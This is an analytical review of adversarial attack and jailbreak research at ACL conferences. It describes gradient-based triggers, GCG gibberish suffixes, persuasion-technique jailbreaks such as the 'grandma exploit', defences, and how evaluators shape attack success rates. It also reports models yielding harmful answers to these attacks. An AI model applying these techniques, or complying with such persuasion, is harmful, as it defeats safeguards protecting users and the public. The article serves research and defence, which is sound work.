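# Adversarial attacks and jailbreak research at Association for Computational Linguistics conferences

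## How did attacks on language models begin at ACL conferences, and what did the 2019 trigger paper show?

An adversarial attack on a language model is an input designed to make the model fail. Researchers have published such attacks at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) since 2017. Early attacks made text classifiers and question-answering systems give wrong answers, while later ones get chat models to answer requests that their developers trained them to refuse. Attack papers usually report a success rate and publish a working method, which raises recurring questions in the literature about what the rates measure and what authors owe developers and the public before they publish.

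### The venues and the vocabulary

*ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) describes the ACL as a scientific and professional society for people who work on computational problems in human language. "ACL venues" here means the annual ACL meeting, EMNLP (the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing), the regional conferences NAACL and EACL, the Findings volumes and the journal TACL. The ACL Anthology, an open archive, holds their papers. Authors now submit a conference paper first to ACL Rolling Review, a common pool in which reviewers assess it and an area chair weighs their reviews. They can then commit the reviewed paper to a particular conference, whose chairs accept it for the main programme, place it in Findings or reject it. *The 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026), the front matter of that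 year's proceedings, reports 12,148 submissions, of which the chairs accepted 2,296 for the main conference and 2,163 for Findings. A single review cycle in May 2026 then drew 17,087 papers, and since October, under ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), the society has capped submissions at what its reviewers can handle.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), publishes a taxonomy and glossary of the wider field, adversarial machine learning. A few terms are enough for the ACL literature. An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered to make a model err. An attacker with *white-box* access can see the model's internals, especially its gradients (the derivatives that show how the model's error changes as its input changes), while one with *black-box* access can only send inputs and read outputs. An attack *transfers* when it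 also works on a model it was not built for. A *universal trigger* is a short string that causes the same error when added to almost any input.

Two more terms are mainly from the era of chat models. *Red teaming* means attacking a system to find its faults before others do, and a *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers usually measure attacks by their *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, that an evaluator counts as successful attacks. The *evaluator* may be a word list, a classifier, another language model or a person.

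### Why text is harder to attack than images

The idea of an adversarial example came to language research from computer vision. Given a model $f$ and an input $x$, the attacker looks for the nearest input $x'$ that gets a different label:

$$\min_{x'} \lVert x - x' \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

Images are fairly easy to attack because pixel values are continuous. An attacker can measure the distance between two images, use the gradient to decide how to change each pixel, and make changes too small for a person to see. Text is harder because it consists of separate symbols. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) notes that there is no obvious distance between two words or sentences, and that an attacker cannot simply follow a gradient from one word to the next, because there is nothing in between.

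The need to preserve meaning also makes text harder to attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) points out that readers notice a changed word, and that the change can reverse a sentence's meaning. If someone replaces "good" with "bad" in a film review and the sentiment classifier changes its verdict, the classifier is right. An attacker must change the model's answer without changing the correct one.

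### Two forerunners

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (EMNLP 2017), Jia and Liang attacked models by adding to the original text without changing it. They used SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which the answer is always a stretch of the paragraph. They ended each paragraph with an added sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it. A program swapped names, numbers and adjectives in the question, invented an answer of the right type and turned the result into a statement. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar and removed sentences that contradicted the true answer. A question about an ABC division and domestic television, for example, led to a statement about an NBC division and foreign television. The attack used whichever of up to five such sentences lowered the model's score most. Across sixteen published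 models, the average F1 score, which measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. When a search could instead pick any ten English words, regardless of grammar, the average for four models fell to 6.7%.

Adding one sentence picked at random lowered crowdworkers' score only from 92.6 to 89.2, while the sixteen models averaged about 47 on the same test. Jia and Liang called the models' weakness overstability, meaning that they could not tell a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it. Image attacks exploit the opposite weakness, oversensitivity to changes that do not matter. Retraining a model on such sentences helped only against the same form of attack. It raised the model's score from 34.8 to 70.4, but the retrained model scored only 39.2 when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the front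 of the paragraph and used different fake answers.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), a paper for ACL 2018, showed how to use gradients to attack a model that reads news stories character by character and sorts them into four subjects. The model represents each character as a row of zeros with a single 1 in it. An attacker can't change a character by a fraction, but can still calculate the derivative of the model's error with respect to each entry in the row. Subtracting the derivative for the old character from the derivative for the new one estimates how much the error would grow if the attacker swapped them. The attacker can therefore rank every possible single edit with one forward and one backward pass, instead of running the model once for each edit. A search then combines the best edits.

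In one story, a single wrong letter in the word "mood" changed the classifier's label from World, at 57% confidence, to Sci/Tech, at 95%. The attack produced a wrong label with at least 0.9 confidence for more than 90% of the texts. At the looser threshold of 0.5, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average, and human readers lost less than two points of accuracy on the altered texts. Readers can understand a word despite a typo, but replacing the word may change the meaning of the text. For a sentiment classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed swaps only between closely related words of the same part of speech. Under those rules they could make 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the reviews that the model had classified correctly.

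### One string for every input

Both attacks tailored their changes to each text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, presented at EMNLP in Hong Kong in November 2019, Wallace, Feng and colleagues looked for a single string that would work on all texts. Such a string is a security concern because anyone who has it can use it without skill or access to the model's internals, and can pass it on to others. Computer vision researchers had already found universal perturbations for images, and Wallace and colleagues introduced a search that could handle words.

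The objective is

$$\underset{t_{adv}}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}} \left[ \mathcal{L}\big(\tilde{y},\, f(t_{adv};\, t)\big) \right]$$

Here $t$ is a text from the dataset $\mathcal{T}$, $t_{adv}$ is the trigger placed in front of it, $f$ is the model and $\tilde{y}$ is the output the attacker wants. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ shrinks as the model's output gets closer to $\tilde{y}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over the dataset. Minimising this average makes the trigger universal, whereas an ordinary attack minimises the loss for a single $t$.

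A vocabulary of 20,000 words yields eight trillion three-word triggers, too many to try, so the search adapts a shortcut from Ebrahimi and colleagues. A language model turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position in space. The gradient, averaged over a batch of texts, gives the slope of the loss at the current trigger word's position. If that slope were the same everywhere, multiplying it by the step from the current word to another word would give the change in loss. The search ranks all possible replacements this way, with one multiplication per vocabulary word. Because the slope actually varies, this first-order approximation is often wrong about individual words, so the search also scores promising candidates on real examples and keeps those with the lowest loss before it goes on. The attacker needs white-box access to some model, though not necessarily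 the one they finally want to attack.

### What one word did to inference models

The simplest results come from natural language inference. The model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or cannot be true (contradiction). For example, "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors." The standard dataset, SNLI, consists of such pairs.

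Wallace and colleagues put the single word "nobody" in front of every hypothesis. The accuracy of one model, ESIM, on entailment pairs fell from 89.49% to 0.03%. A second model, which had been used in the search for the trigger, fell from 89.46% to 0.15% and labelled 99.43% of the pairs contradictions. A third model, which had a different kind of word embedding and was not used in the search, fell from 90.88% to 0.50%, a clear case of transfer.

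"Nobody" is a negation, so a hypothesis that starts with it may no longer follow from the premise. The paper reports no test with human readers like the one Jia and Liang ran. But "championship" negates nothing, and it also took all three models' accuracy below 1%. The abstract gives the drop as 89.94% to 0.55%. The starting figure is the mean of the three models, and 0.55% matches their mean under "championship"; under "nobody" the mean is 0.23%.

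Triggers worked better on some labels than on others. On contradiction pairs, the best ones lowered the three models' accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average, and the researchers could rarely push a model towards predicting "entailment". They suspected that the models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, an overlap that a fixed trigger cannot produce. Triggers had an intermediate effect on sentiment classifiers. Adding three words to the start of film reviews cut one model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, even though the researchers had excluded words that express sentiment themselves.

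### Where the 72% comes from

For reading comprehension, Wallace and colleagues put a trigger containing their target answer in front of the paragraph. They chose the answer beforehand (a violent phrase for "why" questions; a name, a date and a place for the others) and searched only for the words around it. They counted an attack as successful if the model returned exactly that answer. The table shows the success rates on BiDAF, the model they attacked directly, for this attack and two weaker ones: the target answer alone, and the target answer among words that often appear next to answers of that type in the data.

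| Question type | Phrase alone | Phrase among associated words (best of 20) | Trigger from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 48.3% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 44.0% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 46.7% |

For "when" questions, the bare date already worked more than a quarter of the time, so the search added about 15 points rather than 44.

The much higher figure for "why" questions in the abstract, 72%, comes from a different string and a different model, though readers could reasonably take it for the attack's success rate. On BiDAF, the full trigger worked for 31.6% of the 155 "why" questions. The same string worked for 49.7% on a version of BiDAF with ELMo embeddings, which represent a word according to its context, although the search had never used that model. The authors then deleted words from the trigger, querying the ELMo model to find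 the best reduction, and the shorter string succeeded on 72.9%. On the original BiDAF, every deletion made the trigger weaker. The 72% is a real result, but the plain transfer rate is 49.7%, because the authors had adjusted the shorter string on the model they were testing. The "who" trigger transferred much less well, falling from 48.3% on BiDAF to 4.2% on the ELMo model.

### Racist text from GPT-2

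The last target was GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019. A generator has no single wrong answer, so Wallace and colleagues searched for a trigger that made racist continuations in general more likely. They then read 100 samples that the 117-million-parameter version generated from the trigger alone, and found explicitly racist statements in 63% of them. The same trigger produced such statements in 58% of samples from the 345-million-parameter version, which they had not used in the search. As a control, they prompted the smaller model with just one word of the trigger, and only 2% of the samples were explicitly racist.

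These numbers are less reliable than the ones for inference. An SNLI label is either right or wrong, but here a person had to decide what counts as racist, a judgement the authors call highly subjective. For the smaller model, the four categories used to sort the samples also add up to 110%, though each sample should fall into only one. Neither problem is large enough to explain the gap between 63% and 2%.

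The paper includes the trigger, and the code is public. The attack was not a jailbreak by the definition above, because GPT-2 had no refusal training for an attacker to defeat. Its aim, like that of later jailbreak research, was to get harmful text out of a general-purpose model.

### Triggers as a way to study models

Wallace and colleagues also wanted to find out what the models had learned. A string that works on nearly all texts points to a general pattern in the model's behavior, and possibly to a flaw in its training data, whereas an attack on one text may exploit an oddity of that text.

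For SNLI there was a known flaw to compare with. Crowdworkers had written the hypotheses, and they had taken shortcuts: asked for a sentence that contradicts a photo caption, many reached for a negation. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without ever seeing a premise it picked the right label for 67% of the pairs, where always choosing the commonest label gives 34.3%. They traced the clues with pointwise mutual information,

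$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{P(c \mid w)}{P(c)}$$

where $P(c)$ is how common the label $c$ is overall and $P(c \mid w)$ is how common it is where the word $w$ occurs. The value is high when a word turns up with a label more often than chance would predict. "Nobody" was among the strongest signs of contradiction. In *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018), a separate analysis of a trained SNLI model, it was the most important input word in every contradiction example that contained it.

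The gradient search found the same word without drawing on this work. Wallace and colleagues found that "nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction of any word in the dataset, and that most of their other triggers ranked near the top for the label they induced. They also took "no", "tv" and "naked" straight from the PMI list, without any search, and each word cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to below 4%. Since the link held in both directions, these triggers almost certainly worked because the models had learned the crowdworkers' habits.

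The triggers for reading comprehension were harder to explain. Some of their words made sense, such as "because", which is the word most strongly associated with the text just before the answer to a "why" question. Others, such as "how" in the same trigger, never occur near such answers in the data. As the table shows, triggers made from associated words did little better than the bare phrase, and they failed completely for "why" questions. Word order also mattered, and shuffling the "why" trigger reduced its success rate on BiDAF from 31.6% to an average of 1.7%.

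In another experiment, the researchers cut every question down to its question word, such as "when" or "who", and applied the triggers again. Success rose to 100% for "who", "when" and "where" and to 96% for "why". BiDAF was evidently selecting a phrase of the right type, such as a date for "when" or a name for "who", and the rest of the question had sometimes kept it from choosing the planted answer. This explains why a planted date works, but the paper leaves open why one arrangement of odd words around the date works so much better than another.

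All of these models are long superseded, and their failure rates are no guide to current systems. The paper matters historically for its universal string and the gradient search that finds it. Its triggers transferred readily between models, but *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that triggers from a newer gradient search do not transfer reliably to chat models trained on preferences.

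## How did the research turn to jailbreaks, and what did the 2024 persuasion study find?

For several years after the trigger paper, researchers kept attacking text classifiers, mostly by swapping words for near-synonyms. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" in "Perfect performance by the actor", for example, changed one sentiment classifier's prediction from 99% positive to 100% negative. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give this example in *TextAttack*, a toolkit that put 16 published attacks into a common form so that researchers could compare them on the same models and recombine their parts.

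Many of these attacks had to keep the altered text natural and close to the original. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (EMNLP 2022), Chen, Gao and colleagues objected that real attackers don't care about this. Someone trying to get an insult past a filter only needs readers to understand it, however mangled it looks. Their crude attack added typos, stray spaces and distracting words. On a set of hateful tweets, it beat the filter 72.4% of the time, with about 19 queries per text. TextFooler, a well-known attack that substitutes synonyms, succeeded 10.4% of the time with 78 queries, and human raters found that it often destroyed the hateful meaning. Against spam filters, neither attack succeeded more than 7% of the time.

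In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, also at EMNLP 2022, Perez, Huang and colleagues attacked a 280-billion-parameter chatbot with test questions written by a second language model. A classifier judged whether the replies were offensive. Of half a million questions, 3.7% drew an offensive reply. The strongest method drew one more than 40% of the time, though 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Unlike the triggers of 2019, these were fluent questions that a user might ask.

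Meanwhile, developers were training chat models to refuse harmful requests, so getting past those refusals became the attacker's goal. In Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other types showed no such trend.

The best-known automatic jailbreak appeared as a preprint in July 2023, not at an ACL venue. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched for a string of gibberish that makes a model agree to a harmful request when appended to it. Their method, GCG, builds on the token searches of 2018 and 2019. It uses gradients to rank token replacements, as Ebrahimi and colleagues did, and seeks one string that works on many inputs, as Wallace and colleagues did. Strings developed on open models succeeded on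 up to 84% of requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but on only 2.1% of requests to Claude.

### Persuasion as an attack

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* that chat models respond to the kind of persuasion people use on each other every day. They used no gibberish or gradients. The paper won the Best Social Impact Paper Award at ACL 2024 in Bangkok.

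The 2024 persuasion study argues that earlier attackers treated a model either as an algorithm to break with odd inputs or as a follower of instructions that could be given a role or a fictional scene. It proposes treating the model as a partner in conversation instead. A Reddit user had already done this with the "grandma exploit", an emotional appeal that got a chatbot to explain how to make a bomb.

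Zeng and colleagues suggest that persuasion works on language models because they learn to respond to it from their training text, and point out that the word "persuasion" occurs more than 1.5 million times in C4, a large collection of web pages. The explanation is plausible, but the count is weak support for it, since people who are trying to persuade someone seldom use the word.

To make the idea testable, they built a taxonomy of 40 persuasion techniques from work in psychology, communication, sociology, marketing and language processing. Each entry has a name, a definition and an example that uses the technique to persuade someone to quit smoking. Logical appeal, for instance, means using reasoning to influence people, not necessarily with much information. The paper says it groups the techniques into 13 broad strategies, but its table lists 15. It classifies 31 techniques as ethical,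 including expert endorsement, compliments, storytelling and time pressure. It classifies the other nine, such as threats, false promises and rumours, as unethical because they harm the person being persuaded.

### The scan of GPT-3.5

The first experiment measured which techniques work for which kinds of harm. Zeng and colleagues took 14 risk categories from OpenAI's usage policies and had GPT-4 write three harmful requests for each, 42 in all. A language model then rewrote every request 20 times with each technique, producing 33,600 prompts. In a check, 92.9% of the rewrites used the intended technique.

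GPT-3.5 blocked the plain harmful requests, but persuasive versions succeeded in all 14 categories. The model was most vulnerable to requests involving fraud and illegal activity. It was better at resisting those involving hate, harassment and violence, perhaps because developers had clearer definitions of toxic text to use in training. Logical appeal and endorsement by an authority were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% in some categories, while threats were comparatively ineffective.

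How well a technique worked also depended on the subject of the request. Logical appeal worked well for requests about practising law without a licence and poorly for political campaigning, while appeals to negative emotions did the reverse. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a developer can't solve the problem by blocking a few techniques. That seems right, but differences between particular combinations of technique and subject should be read with caution, because each combination covers 60 prompts made from only three requests, and one unusual request could change the result a good deal.

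A bigger gap is that the scan compares persuasive rewrites with plain requests but not with neutral rewordings, so it can't separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of rewording. Wording does seem to matter by itself. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to 15 open-weight models without any jailbreak, and got harmful answers to about 50% of those phrased in expert jargon and 39% of those phrased simply.

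### Fifty requests and five models

The paper's main results come from its second experiment, which used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a set made by Zou and colleagues (Chen and colleagues' collection of security datasets has the same name but is unrelated). The targets were the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama-2, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2.

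For each request, the attack tried the 40 techniques one at a time, each in a new conversation, and stopped when one worked. A full pass through the techniques counted as one trial. GPT-4 scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a jailbreak. Earlier work had found that GPT-4's scores agreed well with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.792, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

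The table shows the share of the 50 requests that the target model answered under each attack. PAIR is an automated attack in which a language model repeatedly revises its prompt based on the target's replies. Persuasion and GCG each had three trials, and PAIR had three rounds of revision.

| Attack | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 68% | 86% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
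| PAIR | 30% | 42% | 54% | 4% | 4% |
| GCG | 16% | 86% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

With ten trials, persuasion succeeded on 92% of requests to Llama-2, 94% to GPT-3.5 and 92% to GPT-4. A request counts as a success if any one of up to 400 prompts works, so these rates are not comparable with the per-prompt rates in the scan.

On Llama-2, prompts in readable English did more than twice as well as either competing attack. The comparison with GCG is fair there because its search could use the model's own gradients. It is less fair for the closed models, where Zeng and colleagues had to reuse strings built on open models.

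They also report that GPT-4 was easier to persuade than the weaker GPT-3.5, and suggest that a more capable model understands persuasion better and so is more susceptible to it. I would not put much weight on this. GPT-4 was easier to persuade after one trial and after three, but the difference at three trials was one request out of 50, and after ten trials GPT-3.5 was easier to persuade by one request.

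The zero success rates against Claude matter more for the thesis that models yield to persuasion because human text is full of it. If that were so, the Claude models should have yielded too, since they presumably learned from similar text. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's use of feedback from AI models in training may explain the difference, but they could not test this. Whatever the cause, learning from human language evidently did not have to make a model susceptible to these prompts.

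### What stopped it

Zeng and colleagues then tried defences that leave the model unchanged. Some methods try to detect attacks by randomly altering the input or by having the model examine its own output. Against these, persuasion still succeeded on 60% to 92% of requests, depending on the method and the model. Persuasion succeeded less often when the defence rewrote the prompt, or when it added a system prompt (an instruction the model reads before the user's message) telling the model to resist persuasion. The table shows how often persuasion succeeded under each defence, with GPT-4's score on MT-bench, a test of helpfulness on ordinary tasks.

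| Defence | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4's MT-bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Paraphrase the prompt | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
| Split words into different pieces | 24% | 62% | 76% | 8.75 |
| System prompt against persuasion | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
| Untuned summariser | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Tuned summariser | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

A summariser reduces the user's message to its core request before the model sees it. Without the persuasion, the model refuses. The tuned version, which Zeng and colleagues trained on persuasive prompts from their first experiment, nearly eliminated the attack. But it also removed much of what honest users had written, and GPT-4's helpfulness score fell from 8.97 to 6.65. The system prompt barely reduced helpfulness, but 38% of the attacks on GPT-4 still worked. Only 12% worked on GPT-3.5, for which Zeng and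 colleagues recommend the system prompt.

The 2% is probably optimistic, because the summariser was trained on the same family of prompts it was tested against, and nobody rewrote the attack to get around it.

The results for paraphrasing fit poorly with the idea that persuasion made the attacks work. A paraphrase should keep most of an argument while changing its words, and Zeng and colleagues say that it does little to reduce a prompt's persuasiveness. Yet paraphrasing cut the attacks' success rate on Llama-2 from 92% to 34%. Some of the original success may therefore have come from trying many prompts until a particular wording happened to work. The argument itself seems to have mattered more on GPT-4, where 60% of the attacks still worked after paraphrasing.

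### Are all jailbreaks persuasion?

At the end of the paper, Zeng and colleagues suggest that every jailbreak may fundamentally be an attempt to persuade the model. Their evidence is that defences designed against persuasion also stopped other attacks. With the tuned summariser in place, neither PAIR nor GCG succeeded on more than 8% of requests to any of the three models. The system prompt cut GCG's success rate on GPT-3.5 from 86% to 0%. They think GCG's gibberish may be a persuasive message that only the model can read, because GCG searches for strings that make a model begin its reply by agreeing.

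The summariser is poor evidence for this. A GCG string depends on its exact characters, and a summary will drop them whether or not the string is persuasive. The untuned summariser cut GCG's success rate to 0% on Llama-2, 8% on GPT-3.5 and 0% on GPT-4, while the tuned one cut it to 2%, 8% and 0%. Training on persuasive prompts helped greatly against persuasion but not against GCG, although the untuned summariser had left little to improve.

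The system prompt is better evidence because it leaves GCG's gibberish string intact. But the prompt also told the model that it knows right from wrong, which could make it more careful about any harmful request. The extra text could also disrupt a string that GCG had tuned for a different context. Telling these explanations apart would require testing an instruction of similar length that doesn't mention persuasion, and the paper's table of defences doesn't include one.

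The pattern across models is also a problem for the claim that persuasion and gibberish work through the same weakness. If they did, a model vulnerable to one should tend to be vulnerable to the other, but GPT-4 answered 88% of the requests under persuasion and none under GCG. Persuasion failed completely on the Claude models, though Zeng and colleagues cite other work in which elaborate fictional scenarios succeeded. Saying that different models are vulnerable to different kinds of persuasion would stretch "persuasion" to mean little more than "whatever gets an answer", and it is hard to see what result could then count against the claim.

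Not all later researchers have adopted the broad view that other jailbreaks also work by persuasion. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy of jailbreaks that draws on the 40 techniques, puts persuasion in its own category. I think this fits the evidence better. Persuasive prompts clearly got harmful answers from three widely used models, but the case that other jailbreaks work the same way is still weak.

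### Persuasion on newer models

Developers have since retired or replaced all five models, so the 2024 rates do not describe any current system. In *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam (2025) partly repeated the test on six open models, using all 520 AdvBench requests. They used only one of the 40 techniques, logical appeal, which Zeng and colleagues had found to be among the strongest.

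| Model | Plain request | Logical appeal | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19.4% | 71.0% | 85.4% |
| Llama-2 | 1.5% | 31.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3 | 20.0% | 42.3% | 40.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.1% | 33.9% | 86.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.4% | 72.5% | 72.3% |
| Phi-4 | 0.8% | 39.2% | 67.1% |

Logical appeal beat the plain request on every model, including those released in 2025, but it did not repeat persuasion's earlier lead over PAIR. PAIR did better on four of the six models and about equally well on DeepSeek-R1. On Llama-2, the results nearly reversed those of Zeng and colleagues, who reported 68% for persuasion and 30% for PAIR. The set-ups differ too much to call this a failed replication. The newer study used one persuasion technique, a much weaker attack than trying forty in turn, as the older study did. It also detected refusals with a list of phrases, while the older study used GPT-4's scores.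 The results do show that whether persuasion beats other automated attacks depends on how they are compared.

Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam also tested seven principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini and found that the most effective principle depended on the model. Appeals to authority were the most effective of the seven on Gemma 3 and Phi-4 but the least effective on Llama-3. This variation fits the interactions in the 2024 scan and is another reason to doubt that blocking particular techniques would work.

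Each attempt at persuasion in these experiments was a single message. Zeng and colleagues list this as a limitation, because people usually persuade each other over the course of a conversation. In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that analyses the target's last reply at each turn of a conversation, picks one of 40 techniques and writes a new message. It succeeded on 87.3% of attempts on average across four chat models, more than any of the single-turn and multi-turn attacks they compared it with. Like Zeng and colleagues, they found that each model had its own weak points. They offer "psychological profiles" of the four models, such as a rationalist and one that trusts credentials, but call these a conjecture.

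Ordinary users did not do the persuading in any of these studies. The 2024 paper warns about everyday users, but its prompts were written by a purpose-built model, and its ethics statement calls a widespread attack by users fairly unlikely because most people find persuasion hard. Non-experts may not need that skill if a program can choose jailbreaks for them. Shukla and colleagues gave a simple program 70 known jailbreaks and let it learn which ones worked on each of their 15 models. With five tries per request, it got harmful answers up to 97% of the time on average.

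## How large is the literature, and what do its success rates measure?

No one appears to have published a year-by-year count of jailbreak papers at ACL or EMNLP. Existing counts cover broader or related subjects, and each depends heavily on its search terms.

*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025), a survey in the journal TACL, has the most useful count for ACL venues. The researchers started with 11 widely cited papers on language models, including the BERT and GPT-4 papers, and collected the 223,078 works that had cited them by December 2024. They kept those whose title or abstract contained "secur", "attack" or "defen". That left 2,782 papers from 2020 to 2024, about 200 of them at ACL venues, including Findings.

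This count, which Lent and colleagues call a coarse estimate, includes all kinds of security work and misses papers that cite none of the 11 or use none of the three word stems. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025), a study of conference growth, lists 3,526 papers for the annual ACL meeting alone over the same five years, so by this estimate security papers made up less than 6% of what ACL venues published.

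For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) searched abstracts from ACL conferences and workshops in the same years for "safe" or "safety". They found nearly 300 papers, though 28% of the hits were false, and jailbreaking is only one of their topics. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a curated dataset of 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024, but it covers machine learning as a whole, not just ACL venues.

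All these counts end in 2024, and the conferences have grown quickly since, so the current totals are almost certainly higher.

### How repetition raises a success rate

The persuasion study's 92% success rate against GPT-4 means that 46 of 50 requests succeeded at least once in up to 400 attempts (40 techniques, ten trials). If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $n$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

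$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 33% after 40 attempts, 70% after 120 and 98% after 400. An attack that rarely works on a single attempt can therefore have a success rate close to 100% if it is allowed enough attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are much easier to get answered than others. Suppose one request in ten succeeds on 10% of attempts and the other nine never succeed. The average attempt still has a 1% chance of success, but the success rate after 400 attempts per request is only 10%.

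The persuasion study's figures show this effect. GPT-4 answered 88% of the requests within three trials, or up to 120 attempts. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 1.8% chance, and ten trials would raise the rate to 99.9%. The actual rate after ten trials was 92%, so a few requests were evidently far less likely to succeed than the rest.

Counting repeated attempts is reasonable because a real attacker can try again, and a developer needs to know whether a persistent attacker will succeed. But two success rates are comparable only if the attacks had similar numbers of attempts.

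Repeated tries also give the evaluator more chances to make a mistake. If an evaluator wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successful attacks, and its errors are independent, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on 98% of requests after 400 tries at each.

### Eight evaluators, one set of answers

For *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the ACM Digital Library and four AI conferences in June 2025 for papers on red teaming that also mention a framework, taxonomy or guideline. They found 433 papers and kept 76 that attack text models or agents. Of those, 66 reported an attack success rate, but 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or relied on an existing evaluator model.

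Wan and colleagues measured the consequences by scoring the same answers with different evaluators. They used GCG, the gibberish-string attack of 2023, on Llama-2 and Llama-3 with all 520 AdvBench requests. One author labelled the 1,040 answers by hand. The evaluators were a list of refusal phrases, three classifiers, and GPT-4o with four different judging prompts. The table shows the attack success rate under each evaluator and the evaluator's errors relative to the human labels.

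| Evaluator | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Successes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
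| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The lowest and highest success rates, 1.9% and 7.7%, are for the same 520 answers from Llama-3. One evaluator counted 10 successes and another counted 40.

These two evaluators also ranked the models differently. Llama-2 looked more vulnerable under the HarmBench classifier, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. OpenAI Moderation showed a statistically significant difference in the other direction, with Llama-3 more vulnerable. The human labels showed little difference between the models.

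The two evaluators made errors for different reasons. On Llama-3, the HarmBench classifier missed 14 successful requests for misinformation, such as fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama-3 answers that the human annotator had not counted as successes, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. It checks only the answer, so it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb.

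Other disagreements come from different definitions of success rather than from errors. Llama-3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two classifiers flagged it for violence, while other evaluators treated it as parody. Whether the story counts as a successful attack depends on whether success means that the model complied or that its answer could do harm.

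All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, but almost all of those were answers they rejected as unsuccessful. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 answers that the human annotator had labelled successful, so the evaluators disagreed most often about the answers that count towards a success rate.

The success rate also depends on the cutoff score. When GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or higher as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. The persuasion study counted only 5s, so a lenient cutoff does not explain its high rates.

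Large differences remained when the evaluator changed. A second attack, which interferes with the model's internal representation of refusal, succeeded on between 66% and 97% of requests and scored far above GCG with every evaluator. The experiment was limited to one annotator, two older models, and a version of GCG that used less computing power than the original, but it is still good evidence that a gap of a few percentage points between models may come from the evaluator.

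### Willing answers that don't help

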